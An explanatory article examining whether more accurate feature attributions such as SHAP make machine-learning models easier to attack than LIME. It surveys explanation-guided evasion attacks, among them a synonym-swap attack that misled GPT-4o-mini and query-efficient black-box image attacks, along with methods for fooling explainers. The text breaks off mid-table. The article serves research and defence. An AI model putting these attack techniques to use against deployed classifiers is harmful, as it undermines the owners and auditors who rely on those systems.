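# Do more accurate feature-attribution explanations make models easier to attack?

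## What are feature attributions and adversarial attacks, and what does the claim say?

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The features can be the words of a film review, patches of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, most often by altering an input in a way that a person would hardly notice but that changes the model's prediction.

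An attacker who can change only a few features has to choose which ones, and an attribution can guide that choice because it ranks the features by how much they mattered to the model's output. The claim is that more accurate attributions therefore lead to stronger attacks. The most concrete version is about LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for computing attributions. SHAP is reputed to be more accurate, so if the claim is right, an attacker who switches from LIME to SHAP should succeed more often.

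### What an attribution is

A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and outputs a number $f(x)$, usually the probability of some class. An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d)$ in which $\phi_i$ is positive if feature $i$ raised the output and negative if it lowered it. An explainer is any method that computes such a vector. LIME and SHAP both give explanations that are local, meaning each covers a single prediction, and post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training without changing the model.

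An attribution is accurate if it correctly describes what the model does, even where the model is wrong about the world. This is usually called fidelity or faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines it as scores correctly identifying the features relevant to the prediction. Measuring it requires a specific test. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes one such test, which computes the correlation between the attributions of a group of features and the change in the model's output when those features are removed.

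### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME looks for a simple model that imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood:

1. Rewrite the input as a row of on/off switches $x'$. For text, each switch is the presence of a word. For an image, each is a patch of similar pixels, which LIME greys out when the switch is off.
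2. Generate altered copies by switching off random subsets, and query the model for its prediction on each copy.
3. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the weighted predictions, using at most $K$ features. Its coefficients are the attribution.

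As a single objective, with $z'$ the switches of copy $z$,

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses $K$ features or fewer and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick $K$ features with the Lasso (a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero) and then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. For tables of numbers the common implementation alters the copies differently, by adding random noise to the values.

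One of their examples is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen data. LIME's explanation of one post put its weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could use this explanation to find the classifier's flaw, and someone who wanted a post misclassified could use it to choose which words to try first.

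Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation for LIME to find. LIME also has several settings ($D$, $\sigma$, $K$ and the number of copies) whose values are not determined by theory.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to remove that arbitrariness with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for $x$ and its prediction with every feature absent.

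Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added to the features already in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

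The scores add up to the gap, $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. If a credit model predicts default with probability 0.20 on average and 0.65 for one applicant, that applicant's scores sum to 0.45. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that a missing feature scores zero. The second is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, the property about model changes, or both.

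Settling $v$ requires choosing how to represent missing features. Most models cannot take an input with a feature missing, so the explainer has to substitute a baseline value, which can be zero, the feature's average, or values drawn from other records. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much this choice can change the scores, using the two-feature model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline values $(0,0)$, neither feature raises the output without the other, and each scores 1/2. With baseline values $(1,0)$, the whole score goes to the second feature. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution contains an error.

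SHAP and LIME give different scores on the same toy model. Suppose the baseline values are zero and a LIME-style regression is run on the four possible copies, with weight 1 on the full input, 1/2 on each copy missing one feature, and 1/4 on the copy missing both. Each feature then scores 2/3. The scores sum to 4/3 although the gap is 1, and the fitted model returns 8/9 instead of 1 at the input being explained. By the Shapley standard, that is a worse attribution. It still ranks the two features as equal, as SHAP does, so an attacker who used only the ranking would gain nothing by switching to SHAP.

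Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach in general beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, approximates them by sampling. It has the same skeleton as LIME: switch off random subsets, query the model, fit a weighted linear regression. The difference lies mostly in the weights. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features gets weight

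$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature has a weight of 0.1, the same as a copy that keeps nine and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the copy with one surviving feature very little weight because it is far from the original. At $k=0$ and $k=d$ the formula gives an infinite weight, so KernelSHAP requires the regression to fit those two copies exactly. This makes the scores sum to the gap even when the sample is small. TreeSHAP, another member of the family, computes Shapley values exactly and quickly for decision-tree ensembles.

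### Evasion attacks, budgets and access

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the input at prediction time. Given an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an altered input $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is, $c$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images $c$ is often the largest change to any pixel. It can also be the number of features changed, and Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, recount an attack that fooled image classifiers by altering a single pixel. Budgets that count features are where an attribution looks most useful, since the attacker's main decision is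 which features to spend the budget on.

Attacks on text also need a budget for how much the meaning can change. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to pick words in news stories and replaced them with synonyms, keeping only rewrites whose sentence-level similarity to the original was at least 95%. In one story about school funding in New York, changing "state" to "commonwealth" made GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, classify it as business instead of world news. They counted an attack as a success if a correct prediction changed to any other class. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its correct predictions under attack within a stated budget.

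In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model fails later, sometimes only on inputs that carry a secret trigger. Attributions can guide poisoning too, for instance in choosing which features should carry the trigger. But these experiments add a retraining stage, and their success rates are not comparable with those of evasion attacks.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as their budget. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs and usually has a query budget, a cap on the number of predictions they may request. In *XSub* (2024), the attacker also receives an explanation with each output, as might happen if a company showed its customers why a model had refused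 them. But LIME and KernelSHAP need only predictions, so a black-box attacker can also use queries to compute the attributions themselves. This can take many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input for one explanation.

Other papers use similar terms for a different kind of attack, which leaves the prediction unchanged but makes the attribution false. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, accordingly divide the field into attacks on explanations and attacks on predictions that explanations enhance. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked explanations. They built classifiers with a detector that recognised the artificial copies of records that LIME and SHAP generate. The classifiers judged real records purely by race or gender and artificial copies by some harmless feature, so the attributions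 pointed to the harmless feature. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants with predicted risks of reoffending. LIME became sharply easier to fool once the detector's F1 score (a joint measure of its misses and false alarms) passed 0.75, while SHAP became gradually easier to fool from about 0.5. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses the same set-up to test a new explainer. In this set-up the attacker is the model's owner and the victim is an auditor, so a finding that one explainer is easier to fool is not evidence of which explainer better helps an outsider to change predictions.

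### The claim in a form that an experiment could refute

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, give the intuition in its plain form: changing the word with the highest contribution should move the prediction more than changing a word with a lower one. If so, a better estimate of the contributions should mean better choices. To test that, hold the model, the test inputs, the perturbation budget, the query budget and the attack procedure $A$ fixed, and change only the explainer $E$. Over $n$ inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, the success rate is

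$$\text{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{class}\big(A(x_j, \phi_E(x_j))\big) \neq y_j\Big],$$

where $\phi_E(x_j)$ is the attribution that explainer $E$ gives for input $x_j$. The claim predicts that if $E_2$ has higher fidelity than $E_1$, then $\text{ASR}(E_2) > \text{ASR}(E_1)$. Equal rates would count against it, and a reversal would count more.

This experiment is hard to run well. The experimenter has to measure the fidelity of both explainers on the same model and inputs, rather than assume that SHAP is more accurate. If the attack budget is so large that every attack works, or so small that none does, the results would hide a real difference. Besides fidelity, swapping LIME for SHAP can also change the baseline values, the kind of alteration the explainer tries and the number of features that get a score, any of which could affect the success rate. A cleaner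 design would keep one explainer and degrade it on purpose, for example by running KernelSHAP with fewer and fewer samples.

Two other claims are often used in place of this one. The weaker is that an attacker does better with an explanation than without one, and the natural control is the same attack with randomly chosen features. *XSub* makes a similar claim when it describes an inherent trade-off between transparency and model security. The other is that explanation-guided attacks beat ordinary ones. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses explanations to guide the crafting of evasion attacks, and the fair comparison there is with the best attack that uses no explainer. That attack can be hard to beat. TextFooler, which *destroR* (2025) lists among the standard black-box attacks on text, already computes a crude attribution by ranking words by importance before it substitutes synonyms.

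Evidence for either of these claims does not settle the original one. For example, LIME and SHAP could both beat random choice by a wide margin but tie with each other, or SHAP could beat LIME while a plain gradient attack beats both. Gniewkowski and colleagues' synonym attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 7.65% of the English news stories in their test set. SHAP chose the words every time, so we can't tell from that figure whether LIME would have chosen worse ones.

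## Why would a more accurate attribution help an attacker?

An attribution can help an attacker choose which features to change and which way to move them. Both are good reasons to expect more accurate attributions to make a model easier to attack, but they depend on different kinds of accuracy. Choosing features requires a correct estimate of how much each one contributes, while choosing a direction requires a correct estimate of how steeply the output responds to a small change. An explainer can get one of these right without the other. A 2019 theorem that ties explanations to adversarial examples doesn't directly support the claim, because it concerns exact logical explanations, not LIME or SHAP.

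### Which features to change

An attacker who may change $k$ of an input's $d$ features has $\binom{d}{k}$ sets of features to choose from. A 40-word sentence has 780 pairs of words, 9,880 sets of three and 658,008 sets of five. An attacker with a correct ranking of the words can skip this search and change the top $k$.

The attacker also has to pick replacement words, which makes the unguided search far larger. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions of a text with $W$ words and $T$ substitutes for each. With ten synonyms per word, a 40-word sentence has about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$ of them. That is too many to try, so attackers often use greedy search, which tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best one and repeats. An attacker with a ranking can instead go down the list, trying substitutes for one word at a time.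 In the worst case, greedy search takes 8,200 queries on the 40-word sentence and the ranked attack takes 400, plus 40 more if the attacker has to compute the ranking by deleting each word in turn.

Yoo and colleagues tested whether the order matters by rerunning the ranked attack with the words in random order. In one test, the target was BERT, a language model, trained to classify Yelp reviews, and the substitutes came from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The attack succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with a deletion ranking and 72.3% with a random order. Greedy search succeeded on 93.2% but used ten times as many queries as the ranked attack. In other set-ups the ranking hardly mattered. On short film reviews with a stricter rule for synonyms, the attack succeeded on 17.0% with the deletion ranking and 17.6% with the random order. The order probably matters more when the attacker has many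 possible substitutions and each one brings the text closer to the limit on how much it may differ from the original.

The same experiments give some evidence on how better rankings compare with worse ones. A ranking that also accounted for how far the best available substitute moved the prediction raised success on the Yelp reviews to 95.1%, though it needed 1,300 queries. A ranking by gradient size, which requires white-box access, reached only 77.6%. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion rankings did at least as well as the gradient ranking in 12 of 15 scenarios. A likely reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a much smaller change than swapping a word.

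Taking the top $k$ features is only guaranteed to be the best choice when the features' effects are additive. When features interact, LIME and SHAP can rank them differently, and SHAP can then give the stronger attack. For example, a model might give a review 1 point if it contains "superb" or "moving" (or both), add 0.4 points if it contains "classic", and call the review positive if the total is above 0.5. A review with all three words scores 1.4, and the attacker is allowed to delete two of them.

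- Deleting words one at a time suggests that only "classic" matters, because "superb" and "moving" are each enough without the other.
- A LIME-style regression that halves a copy's weight for each missing word gives "classic" 0.4 and the other two 1/3 each. The attacker deletes "classic" and one other word, and the review still scores 1.
- SHAP gives "superb" and "moving" 1/2 each. The attacker deletes both, the score falls to 0.4 and the review becomes negative.

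But the opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose the model gives 1 point only if "superb" and "moving" both appear, and 0.6 for "classic". The threshold is 0.8, and the attacker can delete one word. The regression now gives 2/3 to each of the paired words, so the attacker deletes "superb" and the score drops from 1.6 to 0.6, below the threshold. SHAP gives the paired words 1/2 each and ranks "classic" first, so the attacker deletes "classic" and the review stays positive at 1. LIME's extra weight on copies close to the original seems to suit an attacker who will make few changes.

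An explainer's contribution to the ranking also depends on what the attacker can see. If the model returns only a label, deleting one word almost never changes it, so ranking words by deletion is useless. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, therefore run LIME on the labels alone. In their tests, local explainers had no significant advantage over deletion when the model's scores were visible, so they expected an explainer to be most useful when only the label is.

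### Which way to move them

For a small change $\delta$, the output of a smooth model changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient. If the attacker moves a distance $r$ along a direction $e$ of length 1, the change is

$$r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $e$ and the gradient. A white-box attacker can set $\cos\theta$ to 1, or to −1 to push the output down. A black-box attacker who picks a random direction typically gets a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For an image made of 270,000 numbers, that is 0.002, so an attribution can be a poor estimate of the gradient and still be a great deal better than a guess.

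Black-box attackers normally need many queries to estimate the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2018) say the basic method, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, takes hundreds of thousands of queries for one attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They proposed using "gradient priors", meaning anything the attacker already knows about where the gradient is likely to point, and an attribution could clearly serve as one.

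Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out how much such a prior is worth. Their prior was the gradient of a different model that the attacker could inspect, but the mathematics applies to any direction. They measured an estimate by how much of the gradient's squared length it captures after the best rescaling. Two special cases of their formula are enough here. An estimate from $q$ random directions captures a share $q/(d+q-1)$, and a prior with cosine $\alpha$ to the gradient captures $\alpha^2$ without any random directions at all. Setting the two equal gives the number of random directions that the prior replaces:

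$$q = \frac{\alpha^2 (d-1)}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

With 270,000 dimensions, a prior whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 is as useful as about 2,700 random directions. A cosine of 0.2 is equivalent to about 11,000, and a cosine of 0.5 to about 90,000. The closer the prior is to the gradient, the more queries it saves. This is the best theoretical argument that more accurate attributions help an attacker, provided that "more accurate" means "closer to the gradient".

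Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, applied the idea to explanations. Their attacker receives an attribution $e$, scaled to length 1, along with the model's output. The attacker mixes it with random vectors $u$ to get $B$ search directions:

$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e.$$

The setting $\lambda$ runs from 1 (ignore the explanation) to 0 (use nothing else). The attacker queries the model a little way forwards and backwards along each $u_b$, multiplies $u_b$ by the difference in output, and averages the results. To a good approximation the average is

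$$\widehat{\nabla f} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} u_b u_b^{\top}\,\nabla f(x).$$

This estimate can go wrong because the random vectors scatter it (variance) or because the explanation pulls it in a wrong direction (bias). If the random vectors have independent standard normal entries, the variance with $n$ features is

$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{B}\Big[(n+1)\lambda^2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\big(1+(n+2)\cos^2\theta\big)\Big]$$

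and the squared bias is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta).$$

(Quan and colleagues print a smaller second term in the variance, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)\cos^2\theta$, which is correct only for $n=1$. Their conclusion survives. In both versions the variance is $(n+1)\|\nabla f\|^2/B$ when the attacker ignores the explanation, and it falls steadily to zero as they rely on it more.)

They describe the attacker's advantage as this reduction in variance, which explains why an attacker might use an explanation at all. The variance falls whatever $e$ is, even if $e$ is random numbers, so the reduction doesn't depend on the explanation's accuracy. Accuracy helps only by reducing the bias, which disappears when the explanation points exactly along the gradient.

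The derivation also doesn't explain the size of the measured gains. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which lowers the variance by at most 19%, but the best explanations cut the number of queries tenfold. The difference may be due to scale. The derivation uses random vectors of length about $\sqrt{n}$ alongside an explanation of length 1, and shorter random vectors would give the explanation much more influence.

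### What happened with different explainers

Quan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 100 images that it classified correctly. In one setting, the attacker saw the model's probabilities and tried to produce any wrong label. In the other, the attacker saw only the top label and tried to produce a particular wrong one, with a larger perturbation budget. The attacker received either no explanation or an explanation from one of six explainers, which included LIME but not SHAP.

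Three of the explainers are close relatives. The plain gradient is the vector of slopes at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each entry by the distance travelled, so that its scores add up to the change in output, as SHAP's do. The success rates for the attack that mixes the explanation into the search directions were:

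| Explanation | Probabilities visible, 1,000 queries | Probabilities visible, 8,000 queries | Label only, 1,000 queries | Label only, 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 76.3% |

Quan and colleagues summarise the gain for all three as a roughly tenfold cut in queries, which fairly describes the early part of the attack. But when probabilities were visible, the attacks using SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients eventually made no progress over another seven thousand queries. By then, the attacker with no explanation had nearly caught up with the one using Integrated Gradients. This is what we would expect from the bias term when an explanation is only roughly aligned with the gradient.

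The other explainers did worse in this attack. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation to produce cleaner pictures, and Grad-CAM highlights broad regions of an image. In the label-only setting, using either as a search direction was worse than using no explanation. Guided Backpropagation did poorly even though it was included in the study for its good result on a published test of explanations. That test removes the highest-scoring features, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy.

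A second attack used only the size of each score, without its sign, so the attacker knew which pixels mattered but not whether to make them lighter or darker. Comparing the two attacks roughly separates the benefit of each kind of information. With the gradient as the explanation, removing the signs reduced the success rate from 76.7% to 10.0% at 1,000 queries and from 83.3% to 46.7% at 8,000. Over the whole attack, unsigned scores from the three gradient-based explainers still cut the number of queries by a factor of three to five when the attacker could see probabilities, and by a factor of about two otherwise. LIME gave little improvement, perhaps because on images it scores whole patches rather than pixels.

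In a third attack, the attacker trained a substitute model to reproduce both the predictions and the explanations, then used the substitute's gradients. This raised the success rate with SmoothGrad at 1,000 queries from 26.7% to 60.0% when the attacker could see probabilities. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation now reduced the number of queries by a factor of two to three. Explanations that mislead when used as attack directions can evidently still contain information that an attacker can extract by training a substitute.

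Most of this evidence compares attacks that use an explanation with attacks that don't. The label-only experiment also includes a stronger baseline, an existing attack called QEBA that uses gradients from five substitute models and no explanation from the target. QEBA reached 39.0% at 8,000 queries, well below the attacks using any of the three explanations in the table. The comparison between explainers is more relevant to the claim, and those closer to the gradient mostly helped the attack more. Integrated Gradients, the method most like SHAP, helped least of the three, which suggests that SHAP may not help much either.

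LIME has a closer connection to gradients than its results on images suggest. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version for continuous features that samples copies from a normal distribution around the input and fits an ordinary linear regression. They proved that with enough samples it gives the same answer as SmoothGrad. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, the score for feature $i$ is

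$$\frac{\text{cov}(f(a), a_i)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a random copy. But a standard black-box attack estimates much the same quantity when it pushes the input in random directions and averages the responses. So a black-box attacker who runs this version of LIME themselves is doing the gradient estimation that they would have done anyway, and paying for it in queries. The saving comes when somebody else supplies the explanation.

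### Two correct attributions that favour different attacks

An explainer that measures slopes and one that measures contributions can both be accurate about a model and still rank different features highest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of two investments, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment has the larger slope, 10 compared with 1.05. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes more, 1,050 compared with 100.

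Here is a case where this decides which attack works. A classifier computes

$$\text{score} = 3a - 2b + 0.5c - 2.2$$

and returns the positive class when the score is above 0. The input is $(a,b,c) = (1, 0.5, 2)$, with a score of 0.8, and the baseline values are $(0.8, 0, 0)$, with a score of 0.2. SHAP multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its baseline value, which gives 0.6, −1 and 1. These sum to the gap of 0.6. LIME without binning recovers the slopes 3, −2 and 0.5.

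| Feature | Slope (LIME) | SHAP score | Model's score after a reset to baseline | Model's score after the most damaging move of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| $b$ | −2 | −1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.65 |

If the attacker can reset one feature to its baseline value, only resetting $c$ changes the class, and $c$ has SHAP's highest positive score. An attacker who followed the largest slope would reset $a$ and fail. If the attacker can instead move one feature by 0.3, only moving $a$, which has the largest slope, works. Moving $c$ would leave the score at 0.65. Both attributions describe the model without error, but SHAP is more useful for choosing which feature to reset, while LIME is more useful for choosing a small move.

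Because the model here is linear, an attacker who knows the baseline can convert one attribution into the other. Dividing SHAP's 0.6 for $a$ by its distance from the baseline, 0.2, gives the slope of 3. Many neural networks are instead made of several linear pieces. For such models, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no set of feature scores can both account for the whole output and depend only on the slopes of the piece containing the input. In their example, the slopes are 3 and 1 at each of three inputs, but Integrated Gradients ranks the first feature higher at one input, the second higher at another, and the two equally at the third.

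Some researchers would count only SHAP's numbers as an attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats both kinds of explanation as legitimate and recommends comparing each only with its own kind. However, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes plain gradients and SmoothGrad as measures of sensitivity, unsuitable for describing a feature's individual effect on a prediction. On that stricter view, the example shows that a more accurate attribution doesn't always help an attacker more, because SHAP is the more accurate attribution but an attacker who moves features by 0.3 does better with LIME.

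The example leaves out binning, which the common implementation of LIME for tables applies by default. It divides each feature's range into four bins and records only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. This removes the obvious link to the gradient, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Explaining the Explainer*. For a linear model, the average coefficients are still proportional to the slopes, but the factor differs between features, and a poor choice of settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) interprets the factor as roughly the difference between the feature's average value in the original's bin and its average in the other bins. That makes default LIME more like SHAP with an average baseline than like a gradient, so an experiment that compares "LIME" with "SHAP" on tabular data may not be comparing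 slopes with contributions.

### The logical link between explanations and adversarial examples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a much tighter connection, using a different meaning of "explanation". They define an explanation of a prediction as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. A counterexample is a set defined in the same way for a different prediction. They showed that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

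They illustrate it with rules for whether a customer will wait for a table. There are two explanations for "wait":

- The restaurant has some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

There are three counterexamples:

- The estimated wait is over 60 minutes.
- It is not the weekend, and the number of patrons is something other than "some".
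- The restaurant is in the top price band, and the number of patrons is something other than "some".

Each counterexample contradicts both explanations. Given every explanation, an attacker could compute every counterexample by finding all the minimal, consistent ways to contradict the explanations. They would then choose the counterexample closest to the input and change only the features needed to match it. For a weekday customer at an expensive restaurant with some patrons and a short wait, changing either the number of patrons or the estimated wait would be enough to change the prediction.

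But the attacker needs the full list of explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues tested the theorem on neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black and white, with changes allowed only inside a small patch. For one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels and there were 20 explanations, each a single pixel that guaranteed the classification "5" if fixed at the right colour. The only counterexample turned all 20 pixels white, which changed the classification to "6". Each explanation is completely correct but identifies only one of the 20 pixels the attacker must change. Finding all the explanations takes a lot of computation, since each check is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case) and the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

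Later work brought the result closer to ordinary attacks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the original theorem from a version for a single input. In that version, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a contrastive explanation with $m$ features guarantees an adversarial example that changes at most $m$ features.

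*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a limit on how far the input may move, so an abductive explanation becomes a minimal set of features that, when fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives an example with three features, all equal to 1, and a total movement of at most 1. Changing the first feature to 0 or 2 changes the prediction, but if that feature is fixed, no permitted change to the other two does.

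The same reasoning applies to the three-feature classifier above. The only contrastive explanation is $\{c\}$ if the attacker may reset any of the features to baseline, and $\{a\}$ if the attacker may move the features by a total of 0.3. The logical explanation changes with the attack because its definition includes the permitted changes. SHAP and LIME scores are defined without them, so each could be correct and still point to the wrong feature.

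This is also why the theorem can't be used to predict whether SHAP should give stronger attacks than LIME. Neither explainer proves that a set of feature values is enough to guarantee a prediction, and Ignatiev and colleagues themselves point out that explainers of this kind give no worst-case guarantees. The theorem also doesn't cover degrees of accuracy. A set of feature values either guarantees the prediction or doesn't, so a slightly better approximation of a Shapley value doesn't bring an attacker closer to a counterexample.

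## Is SHAP more accurate than LIME, and by what measure?

SHAP isn't reliably more accurate than LIME. Its reputation comes largely from its axioms, which fix how to divide credit among the features but don't guarantee that the scores predict what the model will do when an input changes. In experiments, either explainer can score higher, depending on the measure, the model and the data. The most popular measure removes the features that an explainer ranks highest and records how far the prediction falls. This is close to what an attacker does, so on that measure the claim that more accurate explanations give stronger attacks is partly true by definition.

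### How to measure fidelity

There is usually no answer key for an attribution, so researchers check it against the model's behaviour. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicts. A deletion test replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with baseline values, giving a copy $x^{\setminus k}$, and records $f(x^{\setminus k})$ as $k$ grows. If the explainer found the features that matter, the output should fall quickly. Some researchers report the area under this curve, where lower is better. Others report the average drop,

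$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x^{\setminus k})\big],$$

where higher is better. A common objection, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) records, is that deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output may then fall because the copy is strange, whether or not the deleted features mattered. A related test, sufficiency, keeps the top features, deletes everything else and checks that the output stays high.

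Deletion tests depend only on how an explainer ranks the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also uses the size of the scores:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual fall. Lower is better. (For SHAP, the tester first divides each score by the feature's distance from its baseline value.)

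Completeness is another name for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, which requires the scores to sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. The error is how far the sum is from that difference. Two of the security studies below use "completeness" to mean other things.

If testers know which features a model uses, they can compute what share of an explainer's top $k$ features are among them. Researchers usually try to control which features the model uses by training it on synthetic data. But the trained model may not rely on the features they intended. *OpenXAI* (2022) relays this criticism of XAI-Bench, an earlier benchmark that tested LIME and SHAP this way.

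Finally, stability is the overlap between the top features from two runs on the same input, $|T_1 \cap T_2|/k$, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top $k$ features. LIME draws new altered copies of the input on every run. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can change the size or even the sign of its coefficients. Sampling affects KernelSHAP too. An unstable explainer must be wrong on some runs, but stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an explainer that gave the same scores to every input would be perfectly stable.

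These tests can give conflicting results even on the earlier toy model, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline values of zero. SHAP gave each feature 1/2, and the LIME-style regression gave each 2/3. Deleting either feature, or both, cuts the output from 1 to 0.

| Test | SHAP | LIME-style regression | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores (should be 1) | 1 | 4/3 | SHAP |
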